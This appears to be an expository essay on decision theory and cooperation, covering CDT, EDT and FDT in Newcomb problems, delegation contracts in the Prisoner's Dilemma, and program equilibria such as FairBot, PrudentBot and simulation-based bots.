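By the theorem, CDT *permits* the best policy, but it may permit worse ones too. In this form of CDT, a policy is acceptable if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, and a drug erases her memory in between. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Theodora reasons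 much as Dorothea does but is more erratic, so her chance of cooperating on each occasion ranges only from 1/6 to 5/6.

CDT permits Dorothea three policies. She can cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy available and gives her about 2.19 on average. She can always defect, which gives her about 2.08. Or she can cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy available and gives her about 1.68. A planner would pick the best of the three. An agent who reaches a policy by asking whether she might be a simulation could get stuck at any of them.

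### Neal's two verdicts

Neal thinks the right choice depends on how the predictor works. He describes predictors that someone with enough money and few ethical scruples could build today. One sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most people in the same category have done. Such a predictor would be far from perfect, but it could easily be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to imply different choices.

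The participant also has to believe that this accuracy applies to her. In Neal's example, a philosophy graduate student who used to be a military intelligence officer might suspect that the record for philosophy students is weak evidence about someone with her background. In that case, one-boxing might not be rational even according to EDT. Where the record does apply, he argues that the rational choice is to take both boxes.

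He reaches the opposite verdict for a nearly perfect predictor, which would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. Here he assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view the simulation would be conscious, and EDT and CDT would both recommend one-boxing. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the participant may do best to choose at random.

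Most planners couldn't influence Neal's realistic predictor either. A resolution to one-box doesn't change anyone's education or blood pressure, so it wouldn't change the prediction. By CDT's standard, a planner who arranged the resolution would lose $1,000, even by acting years ahead. Changing a trait the predictor uses might work better, for example by persuading the agent not to study philosophy. Neal's conclusion may well hold under FDT too, since a correlation with blood pressure seems closer to the smoking lesion than to a model of the agent's reasoning. The exception would be a category whose members all decide by the same procedure as the agent, because their past choices would then show which choice her procedure produces.

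That exception matters for the Prisoner's Dilemma and for voting. Neal recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and staying at home in a large election, if people have only the selfish motives these problems usually assume. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will vote, whereas a CDT agent votes only if she already expects the other nine to. Whether real voters or prisoners are similar enough for the FDT argument to apply is an empirical question, as is the reliability of Lewis's replicas.

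### Agents rewarded for two-boxing

The demon in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge is a problem for any theory that recommends an act because agents disposed to do it end up rich. An FDT agent will sensibly take both boxes from the demon, but she gets $1,000 instead of $1,001,000 because she would one-box in the original problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call this case unfair. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The demon rewards behaviour in a different problem, and one could construct a similar case against any theory. Schwarz doesn't see why his case is less fair than Newcomb's, where the predictor also favours people with a certain disposition.

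In the original problem, though, the disposition that earns the money is a disposition to make the very choice the agent now faces, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge the demon doesn't care how she handles its boxes. This difference is a good reason to ignore Newcomb's Revenge when asking which theory gives the best advice about a given choice, but not when deciding what kind of agent to be, because a planner who installs a disposition has to accept all the rewards and punishments that people give for it.

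Yudkowsky and Soares also lack a precise definition of fairness. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses while others may win. They consider the game unfair to the agent but don't know how to state the reason as a general rule. Without such a rule, the claim that FDT never loses a fair contest is hard to test.

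The other reply is that such demons are rare, while people reward trustworthiness every day. A further comment on Schwarz's post gives a reason to doubt how much this supports FDT. People care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with, so they may have ordinary reasons to honor someone's trust. Many everyday cases of trust would then not be Newcomb problems, and CDT would also recommend honoring that trust.

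How often each case occurs also matters for cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy covers every problem the agent might have met, so its score depends partly on the worlds where a demon pays two-boxers. The earlier figure of $990,000 applies only if her choice in the original problem makes no difference anywhere else. If she initially thought the demon more likely than the predictor, then under the evidential version she should two-box in Newcomb's problem, even after learning that she faces the predictor.

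### Scoring a whole theory

These disputes are partly about how to judge a decision theory. Greene wants to test whole theories rather than single acts. He compares this to testing a medicine, with thought experiments in place of patients. He calls theories designed to pass this test "success-first", and counts Gauthier's, McClennen's and Meacham's among them.

Greene takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and promised a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Both sides are equally good for the pair, so standard game theory suggests choosing at random, which wins half the time. Most people say heads and win more often. Schelling thought the best rule for winning was a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it. Greene likewise wants to find what works before looking for the principles that explain it.

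An agent can also fail because she has false beliefs, which isn't the fault of her theory. Greene therefore tests theories in situations where the agent's beliefs about her circumstances are accurate. He also requires their success to carry over from one problem to the next. EDT fails this requirement because of the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. But the test needs a list of problems and a way to weight them. Greene wants theories that succeed across possible worlds, including some that contain Schwarz's demon.

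Sjölander makes the idea of a test more exact. His models contain one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for her own picture of the world, which may be wrong. He scores a theory by how well people would do if someone imposed it on all of them, so in Newcomb's problem the result depends on whether the predictor can still respond to the change. This differs from comparing the wealth of existing one-boxers and two-boxers, who might differ in other ways too. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, teaching people a theory can't give them the lesion or cure it, so if smoking is harmless, a theory that stops them from smoking only deprives them of a pleasure.

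He proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximize the utility she thinks she herself would get from an act. CDT, as he defines it, instead uses her beliefs about the act's average effect across the population. The two can differ if, for example, smoking harms some people but not others. He proves that personal decision theory gets the best possible score under certain assumptions.

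## What must delegation be like to bring cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

An FDT agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if she knows the other player reasons as she does. Strangers can't assume they reason alike, but each could hand the move to a delegate, such as a lawyer or an employee. A delegate who wants what the planner wants will defect just as the planner would have, so whether delegation brings cooperation depends on what the delegate is told or paid to do, and on whether the other player knows it.

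### Four kinds of instruction

Suppose Ann and Bob are planners, and each writes an instruction that a delegate must follow. The instruction can be fixed ("cooperate") or conditional on what the other side does. It can also be either sealed or visible to the other side before that side commits.

| Instruction | Sealed | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Both planners write "defect" and get 0 | "Cooperate" earns −1 and "defect" earns 0 |
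| Conditional | A secret switch to "defect" pays, so both get 0 | Mutual cooperation is stable, and both get 2 |

Writing a sealed fixed instruction amounts to choosing the move oneself, so both planners write "defect".

Letting Bob see Ann's fixed instruction before he writes his own doesn't help her. If she has written "cooperate", he gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so he defects and she gets −1. Her instruction stays the same whatever he does, so it gives him no reason to cooperate. She does better to write "defect", which earns her 0.

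A sealed conditional instruction fails for a different reason. If both instructions are sealed, the delegates have nothing to respond to, and each makes a default move. Suppose instead that Ann's delegate can read Bob's instruction but Bob can't read hers. He would write "cooperate" if he believed her delegate would copy him. But then Ann could secretly change her instruction to "always defect" and get 3 instead of 2. Bob can foresee this, so he writes "defect".

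An example in Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, shows how visible conditional instructions work. Two divorcing spouses play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can act in person or hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. With the standard payoffs and free lawyers, the spouses get:

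| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires flexible lawyer | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Hires tough lawyer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Cooperates in person | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Defecting in person gives the same payoff as hiring a tough lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and is strictly better when the other spouse also hires one. If both have flexible lawyers and one spouse switches to a tough one, the other lawyer defects too, so her payoff drops from 2 to 0. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, since neither spouse gains by switching alone, though neither loses by switching to a flexible lawyer. A spouse who cooperates in person gets −1 even against a flexible lawyer.

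### Writing a condition that works

The result of delegation depends on what the instructions are conditional on. If both delegates must match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy their instructions. With some other conditions, no outcome satisfies both instructions. For example, Kalai and colleagues describe two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

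Their solution is to let each instruction depend on the other instruction rather than on the final move. A newspaper could require each shop to print a posted price and a rule that depends only on the other shop's posted price. Both shops would then sell at $450. The flexible lawyer's rule also works this way, since it depends on who the other lawyer is.

Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, proves that no list of such instructions can be complete if each one must prescribe a move against every instruction on the list. Given any list, one can write a new instruction that prescribes the opposite of whatever move each listed instruction prescribes against itself. The new instruction therefore differs from every instruction on the list.

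Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting which instructions the players may use, while Wärneryd restricts what the delegates can see. In one of his examples, an instruction belongs to the cooperative class if it tells a delegate to cooperate with delegates of that class, and each delegate learns only whether the other's instruction belongs to it. If both planners write "cooperate with that class and defect against the rest", each gets 2. A planner who instead writes an instruction outside the class gets at most 0. Cooperation is stable although neither delegate can tell a conditional cooperator from one who cooperates with everybody.

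### A fine for defecting

Many delegates have a contract instead of a fixed instruction, and they choose based on what it pays. Suppose Ann's delegate gets the same payoff as Ann, minus a fine of 2 if he defects. Defecting gains him only 1 before the fine, so he cooperates whatever he expects the other side to do.

The contract controls the delegate, but Ann still has to decide whether to sign it. If Bob can sign the same contract, and an unsigned delegate defects, the planners face this table:

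| | Bob signs | Bob does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ann signs | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann does not sign | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with "sign" in place of "cooperate". Each planner wants only the other to sign, so neither does. Making the contracts visible doesn't help, because Ann's delegate will cooperate even if he sees that Bob hasn't signed. Adding another layer, in which somebody fines Ann for not signing, doesn't help either if she can choose whether to accept that arrangement, because she would face the same table again.

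Letting the players pay each other doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied games in which players can make binding offers beforehand to pay each other amounts that depend on the moves. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when the players have complete information and contracts cost nothing.

### Contracts that respond to the other side

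Ann can protect herself by adding a clause that the fine applies only if Bob has signed the same contract. If he hasn't, her delegate is free to defect, and both planners get 0. If he has, both delegates would owe 2 for defecting, so both cooperate and both planners get 2. Signing can no longer leave Ann worse off, and she gains 2 if Bob signs too. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary legal contracts have this form, since each party's commitment is conditional on the other's.

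Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, criticizes earlier work for generally assuming that contracts cannot depend on one another. He drops this assumption and proves a folk theorem, a result that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. His version also holds when the planner can't observe the delegate's actions.

A contract can instead respond to the outcome. Suppose the delegate owes the fine of 2 only if he defects while the other side cooperates. His pay is then:

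| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Delegate defects | 1 | 0 |

Ann's delegate now wants to do whatever Bob's delegate does. If Bob hasn't signed and Ann's delegate can see this, he expects Bob's delegate to defect and does the same, so Ann gets 0 rather than −1. If Ann and Bob have both signed, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a delegate who expects the other to defect still prefers to defect.

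A game with this structure is called a Stag Hunt. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also arrives at a Stag Hunt, but starts with a single benevolent principal who pays two agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one, and according to the paper, there is no reason to expect agents who learn separately to settle on cooperation. The clause about Bob's contract avoids this problem because once both planners have signed it, cooperating is each delegate's best move whatever the other does. But whoever enforces Ann's contract must also be able to check Bob's.

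### Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's theorem

Contracts don't have to mention each other to bring cooperation, as long as the delegates can read them. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) analyses a game in which planners sign contracts with their delegates, the contracts become common knowledge, and the delegates then play. It proves that every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making someone worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, and mutual defection is not. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody could gain by changing their own plan at any stage, including stages that the plans never reach.

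Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes the contract behind this result. It sets a target, and the delegate's pay depends on the planner's payoff up to the target and is flat beyond it. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the target would be 2. In the simplest version, Ann's delegate gets whatever she gets, but never more than 2:

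| | Bob's delegate cooperates | Bob's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's delegate cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Ann's delegate defects | 2 (Ann gets 3) | 0 |

The cap removes Ann's delegate's reason to exploit a cooperator, but he still has a reason to defend her against a defector. Suppose both planners are expected to sign target contracts, and Bob considers an ordinary contract that would pay his delegate the full 3 for defecting alone. Ann's delegate would read it, expect Bob's delegate to defect, and defect too. Bob would get 0 instead of 2, so he has no reason to switch.

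In this example, the contracts alone do not guarantee cooperation. A delegate who faces a cooperator earns 2 either way, so cooperation requires him to break the tie as his planner intended. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium between the delegates, so they must also choose the equilibrium that pays them both more. And if both planners sign ordinary contracts, neither gains by being the only one to switch. A single prediction therefore needs assumptions about how delegates choose between equilibria and which contracts planners can sign. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, ask when a game has only one equilibrium prediction even if players can delegate to an intermediary.

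Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, give a general reason to expect many equilibria. Fershtman and colleagues assumed separable utility, meaning roughly that the value of money to a person doesn't depend on what anyone does in the game. Polo and Tedeschi drop this assumption and prove that planners with enough freedom to shape how their delegates react can sustain, in equilibrium, every outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone, even if the outcome is inefficient. They note that some well-known models have a single equilibrium only because they allow very few kinds of contract.

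That single equilibrium can be worse than no delegation. In a 1987 model by Fershtman and Judd, two firms choose how much to produce, and each owner pays a manager according to revenue and cost. A manager rewarded for revenue produces more than the owner would, and a rival who sees this contract cuts back. Suppose the price is 60 above unit cost when nobody produces and falls by 1 for each unit sold. If the owners choose output themselves, each produces 20 units and earns 400. If only one hires a manager, that owner earns 450 and the other earns 225. If both do, each firm produces 24 units and earns 288, before paying the managers. Each owner is better off hiring a manager whatever the other does, though both would earn more if neither could. They could earn 450 each by producing 15 units each, but contracts of this kind don't lead to that outcome.

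Target contracts also have a practical weakness. Merzoni points out that they fail under moral hazard, when the planner can't check what the delegate does, because the delegate earns the same for a wide range of actions. In the table above, Ann's delegate gets 2 against a cooperator whether he cooperates or defects. If defecting were even slightly less work, he would defect, and Bob's delegate would have no reason to cooperate with him.

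### Contracts that nobody else can see

In all these examples, the other delegate has to know the contract in order to respond to it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that planners can't commit themselves with contracts that outsiders can't observe, in the sense that such delegation leaves a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. His argument assumes that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems between planner and delegate, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so under these assumptions it remains the only Nash equilibrium outcome when contracts are hidden.

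The reason is the same as for sealed instructions. If Ann changes her contract in secret, Bob's delegate can't react to the change, so her best contract is one that makes her own delegate defect, whatever move she expects from Bob's.

Katz thinks his conditions will typically not hold, and shows that when they don't, terms written only to motivate a delegate or to share risk with him may commit him as a side effect. For example, if a cautious delegate has to be insured against losses, outsiders who know this might predict that he will take more risks than the planner would. This gives planners some power to commit, though not necessarily to cooperation.

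*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations where hidden delegation benefits the planner. The benefit depends on whether the planner gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the situation may repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. For example, suppose that, with the standard payoffs, both planners are expected to use the flexible lawyer's rule, but Ann secretly substitutes "defect". If Bob's delegate notices with probability d, Ann gets 0 when he notices and 3 when he doesn't, an average of 3(1 − d). Keeping the rule gives her 2, so she keeps it if d is above 1/3. This assumes that Bob's delegate never thinks Ann has switched rules when she hasn't.

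Hiring a delegate can sometimes change the other side's behavior even if they cannot see the delegate's contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives him $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, she would accept $1, so he makes the low offer. Suppose she can spend $1 in total to hire a delegate on either a tough contract, which pays the delegate to refuse low offers, or a weak one, which pays the delegate to accept anything. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. He may reason that she would not pay for a delegate who accepts low offers, since she could accept a low offer herself for free. He then infers that the contract is tough and makes the high offer,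 which leaves her with $4.

This depends on how the proposer interprets the delegate's presence. If he would treat it as a mistake and still make a low offer, the responder won't hire anyone, which is also an equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok consider this equilibrium less reasonable because people seldom go to the trouble and expense of hiring someone by accident.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't offer the same opportunity. If the tough delegate's threat works, the delegate never has to refuse an offer and the responder loses nothing, but a delegate who promises to cooperate has to keep the promise, which lowers the planner's payoff by 1. Koçkesen and Ok's main result requires a Nash equilibrium of the original game that is better for the planner than the usual outcome, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium. Hume's two farmers don't have one either, although they act in turn, because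 the second farmer always gains by keeping his day's labour. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the analysis to sequential games in which both players can sign hidden contracts. The players can then reach any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each of them more than he could guarantee himself, but the farmers' only Nash equilibrium outcome is to leave each other's corn unharvested.

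### Changing a contract after showing it

A planner who publishes a contract might still amend it in private. Suppose Ann and Bob have both signed the contract whose fine applies only if the other has signed. Ann can then secretly offer to repay her delegate's fine if he defects and give him part of the extra 1 she gains. Ann and her delegate both benefit if Bob's delegate cooperates. But if Bob suspects they can do this, he has no more reason to rely on the published contract than on a hidden one.

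Merzoni notes that economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, even when both would like to. He considers this a strong requirement in many settings. Polo and Tedeschi make a weaker assumption, that secret payments waste some money and larger ones waste more. Under this condition, planners can design contracts that aren't worth renegotiating, and so sustain every equilibrium they could have reached if renegotiation were impossible.

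The same idea can protect the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma from renegotiation. Suppose the delegate pays the fine to Ann, and it costs her 1.05 to get 1 to him secretly. If the fine is 2, she receives 2 and pays 2.10 to compensate him. She loses 0.10, so defecting is still worthwhile because it gains her 1. If the fine is 30, she loses 1.50, which is more than she gains by defecting. Even a small cost of secrecy can therefore make renegotiation unprofitable if the fine is large enough, though the delegate must be able to pay it.

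Open renegotiation can help planners cooperate. Merzoni models two firms whose owners and managers can revise their contracts once, after seeing the rival's contract and before choosing how much to produce. Everyone learns the final terms. The owners can then start with contracts that lead to the highest joint profit, because if either owner departs from them, the other firm's manager will call for new terms and both firms will return to the competitive contracts. In the numerical example above, an owner who tried to earn more than 450 would end up with 288. Merzoni suggests that large companies may meet the openness condition, because shareholders usually have to ratify a chief executive's contract.

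## How can two programs that read each other's code come to cooperate?

A human delegate and his planner can change his contract in private, but a program follows its code. If the other side can read that code, they can see the instructions the program will follow, and they can submit a program of their own that reads the code too.

In a program game, each planner submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither planner would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some of their disk space to public use.

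Mutual defection is still possible in a program game. Two programs that defect regardless of what they read form a program equilibrium, because neither planner gains by replacing only her own program.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The oldest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. According to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later presented it again.

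Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each planner gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, the texts differ and Ann's program defects. Bob then gets 0 if his program defects and −1 if it cooperates. The same goes for Ann, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Neither program has to work out what the other will do, so they can't get stuck in a loop. Each needs its own text for the comparison, but programmers can write programs that reproduce their own code.

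This method works only if the two programs' texts match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. If Bob adds one to his program, each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects. Both planners get 0, although both wanted to cooperate and their programs follow the same rule. An extra space would have the same effect, as would writing one program in another language.

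The planners therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. That is easy if Ann can send Bob her file, but much harder if they write their programs independently or need the programs to do other things as well. Ann could give her program a list of texts to accept, but she would have to think of every acceptable program in advance.

Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld told Filan (2026) about an early tournament in which programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament, analysing the other program's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

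### Searching for a proof

Ann would rather base her program's move on what Bob's program will do than on how he wrote it. Her program could run Bob's and copy its move, but if his does the same, the two run each other forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs start from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Encoding programs as numbers turns a claim about a program's output into a claim about arithmetic.

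FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. The planner has to assume that they are sound. If the axioms were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof, so FairBot would cooperate with every program, including DefectBot, which always defects.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation would fit this rule, but mutual defection seems to fit it too.

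Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. It states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Surprisingly, this means that a consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. For example, if it could prove "if '2 + 2 = 5' is provable, then it is true", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

The proof of the theorem uses the self-referential sentence S, "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose that S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P. We assumed that if P is provable, it is true, so if S is provable, P is true. This is what S states, so we have proved S. Since S is provable, P follows.

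To apply the theorem, let P be the sentence "Ann's FairBot and Bob's FairBot both cooperate":

1. Ann's FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that Bob's does, and Bob's cooperates if there is a proof that Ann's does. The system can prove both facts from the code.
2. If P is provable, there is a proof that Ann's FairBot cooperates and a proof that Bob's does.
3. By step 1, both FairBots then cooperate. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
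4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each FairBot has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

This argument works even if the two programs have different text. Two FairBots cooperate even if their planners wrote them in different programming languages, and they can use different axioms if these have enough in common.

The outcome depends on which move the programs try to prove. If both planners instead write "cooperate unless there is a proof that the other program defects", the same four steps, with the moves swapped, show that both programs defect. If only Bob writes this reversed program and Ann submits FairBot, her program defects and his cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for searches of limited length.

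In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced a related program that looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. When it faces a copy of itself, both halves of this claim describe the same output, so the proof is trivial.

### Proofs of limited length

Nobody could run FairBot as described so far, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program cooperates.

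Two of these FairBots defect if k is too small for them to prove anything useful, but both cooperate once k is large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens if k is extremely large, all of them at first either gave the wrong answer or gave an invalid argument for the right one. They tended to expect each program to wait for the other until both searches ran out.

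Critch shows this by proving a version of Löb's theorem that limits the length of the proof. The usual version guarantees only that a proof exists, however long. A proof about a FairBot with limit k has to include the number k, but writing k takes few symbols. A million, for instance, takes 20 binary digits. The required proof therefore grows far more slowly than k, and it fits within the limit once k is large enough. This assumes that the system can describe its own proofs without making them much longer, which Critch considers realistic for systems designed to make proofs easy to check.

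He extends the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will. The programs can have different code and different limits on proof length, as long as both limits are high enough and each program's limit increases with the length of the other's code. A planner who sets the limit too low gets 0 instead of 2, but doesn't risk −1.

The bigger problem is how long it takes to find the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 possible strings of 100 characters, so a program can't try them all. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that even the limited versions might need impossibly long computations. They claim only to show that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

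### Defecting against programs that always cooperate

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever it reads. FairBot's planner then gets 2, when she could safely have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real flaw, because many things that nobody would think of repaying can be described as CooperateBots. For example, someone with a cold could help the virus by going out and infecting friends, and the virus could hurt its host by mutating into something worse. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends in return.

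They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot each pass both tests, and Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation.

The second test needs stronger axioms. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would exist if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot's second test therefore adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

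Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot only by how they act towards it, so it needs some test involving a third program. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does, so without such a test the program has to treat them alike.

The planner wants to know whether the other program would still cooperate if hers defected, and the test with DefectBot only approximates this. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld also advises care about exploiting CooperateBot, because a clever planner might sometimes submit CooperateBot and sometimes a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Filan points out that real tournaments also attract plenty of badly written programs that are worth exploiting. Whether PrudentBot does better than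 FairBot therefore depends on who writes the other programs. No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes a particular feature of its code, much as Schwarz's demon punishes one-boxers.

### Running the other program

It may be possible to run some programs, such as large neural networks, even if nothing useful can be proved about them. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for two programs to run each other without looping forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it gives its own code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the resulting move.

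Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program. Ann's will probably run Bob's, which will probably run Ann's again, and so on. Each program in the chain has probability ε of ending it by cooperating outright, so the chain continues beyond n runs with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies this move, and the copying continues back to the start. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

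If ε is too large, Bob can profit by defecting, because Ann's program cooperates too often without checking. Let q be the probability that Bob's program defects against Ann's. Hers cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q), which equals 1 − (1 − ε)q. Under the standard payoffs, Bob gains 3 whenever her program cooperates and loses 1 whenever his own does:

Bob's payoff = 3 × [1 − (1 − ε)q] − (1 − q) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q

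If ε is below 2/3, his payoff falls as q rises, so he does best by never defecting. If ε is exactly 2/3, defecting doesn't change his payoff. If ε is above 2/3, he should always defect, which earns him 3ε, or 2.4 when ε is 0.8.

A much smaller ε is safer for Ann, because she loses ε on average against DefectBot, but it also makes the chain longer. The average number of runs is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 1 when ε is 0.5 and 99 when ε is 0.01. With ε at 0.01, about 0.7 percent of chains continue beyond 500 runs. Long chains are a problem if there is a time limit, as in a tournament Filan entered, where programs that took too long were disqualified. Filan also finds it wasteful for two programs to go back and forth so many times only to cooperate. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that software could recognise common cases and skip the repetition.

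Ann doesn't need to understand Bob's code, but she has to be able to run it. His program must also behave the same way in her program's test run as in the real game. If it could tell the two apart, it could cooperate in the test and defect in the game, which would leave Ann with −1. The program game prevents this by giving Bob's program the same input both times.

### More than two players

With three players, each program would have to run two others, each of which would run two more. Let h be the probability that this process ever stops. The first program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise both of the processes it starts have to stop, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and when ε is below one half, h is the smaller one. If ε is 0.1, the programs reach a decision only one time in nine.

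In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this by coordinating when the runs stop. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.05, the count is 3. The program then runs all the players' programs, including itself, on shortened lists whose counts are 2, 1 and 0. A program with a count of 0 moves without running anything, so no chain in this example is more than three runs deep.

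The shortened lists act like earlier rounds of a repeated game. The program bases its move on what every player would have done in each round. For example, it can defect if anyone has ever defected. Many of the runs are duplicates, so the program has to store their results to keep its average running time finite.

The results depend on whether all the programs receive the same list. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if they do, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others could hold her to. For this, the programs must treat the use of private random numbers as an offence and use the same ε and the same source of randomness. Filan worries that planners would then need to agree in advance after all. Oesterheld concedes that this is a drawback, though the programs still stop if their planners choose slightly different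 values of ε.

Simulation can't sustain some of these outcomes without a shared list. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, but at most two can do this, and the others get nothing. The first pirate always has priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

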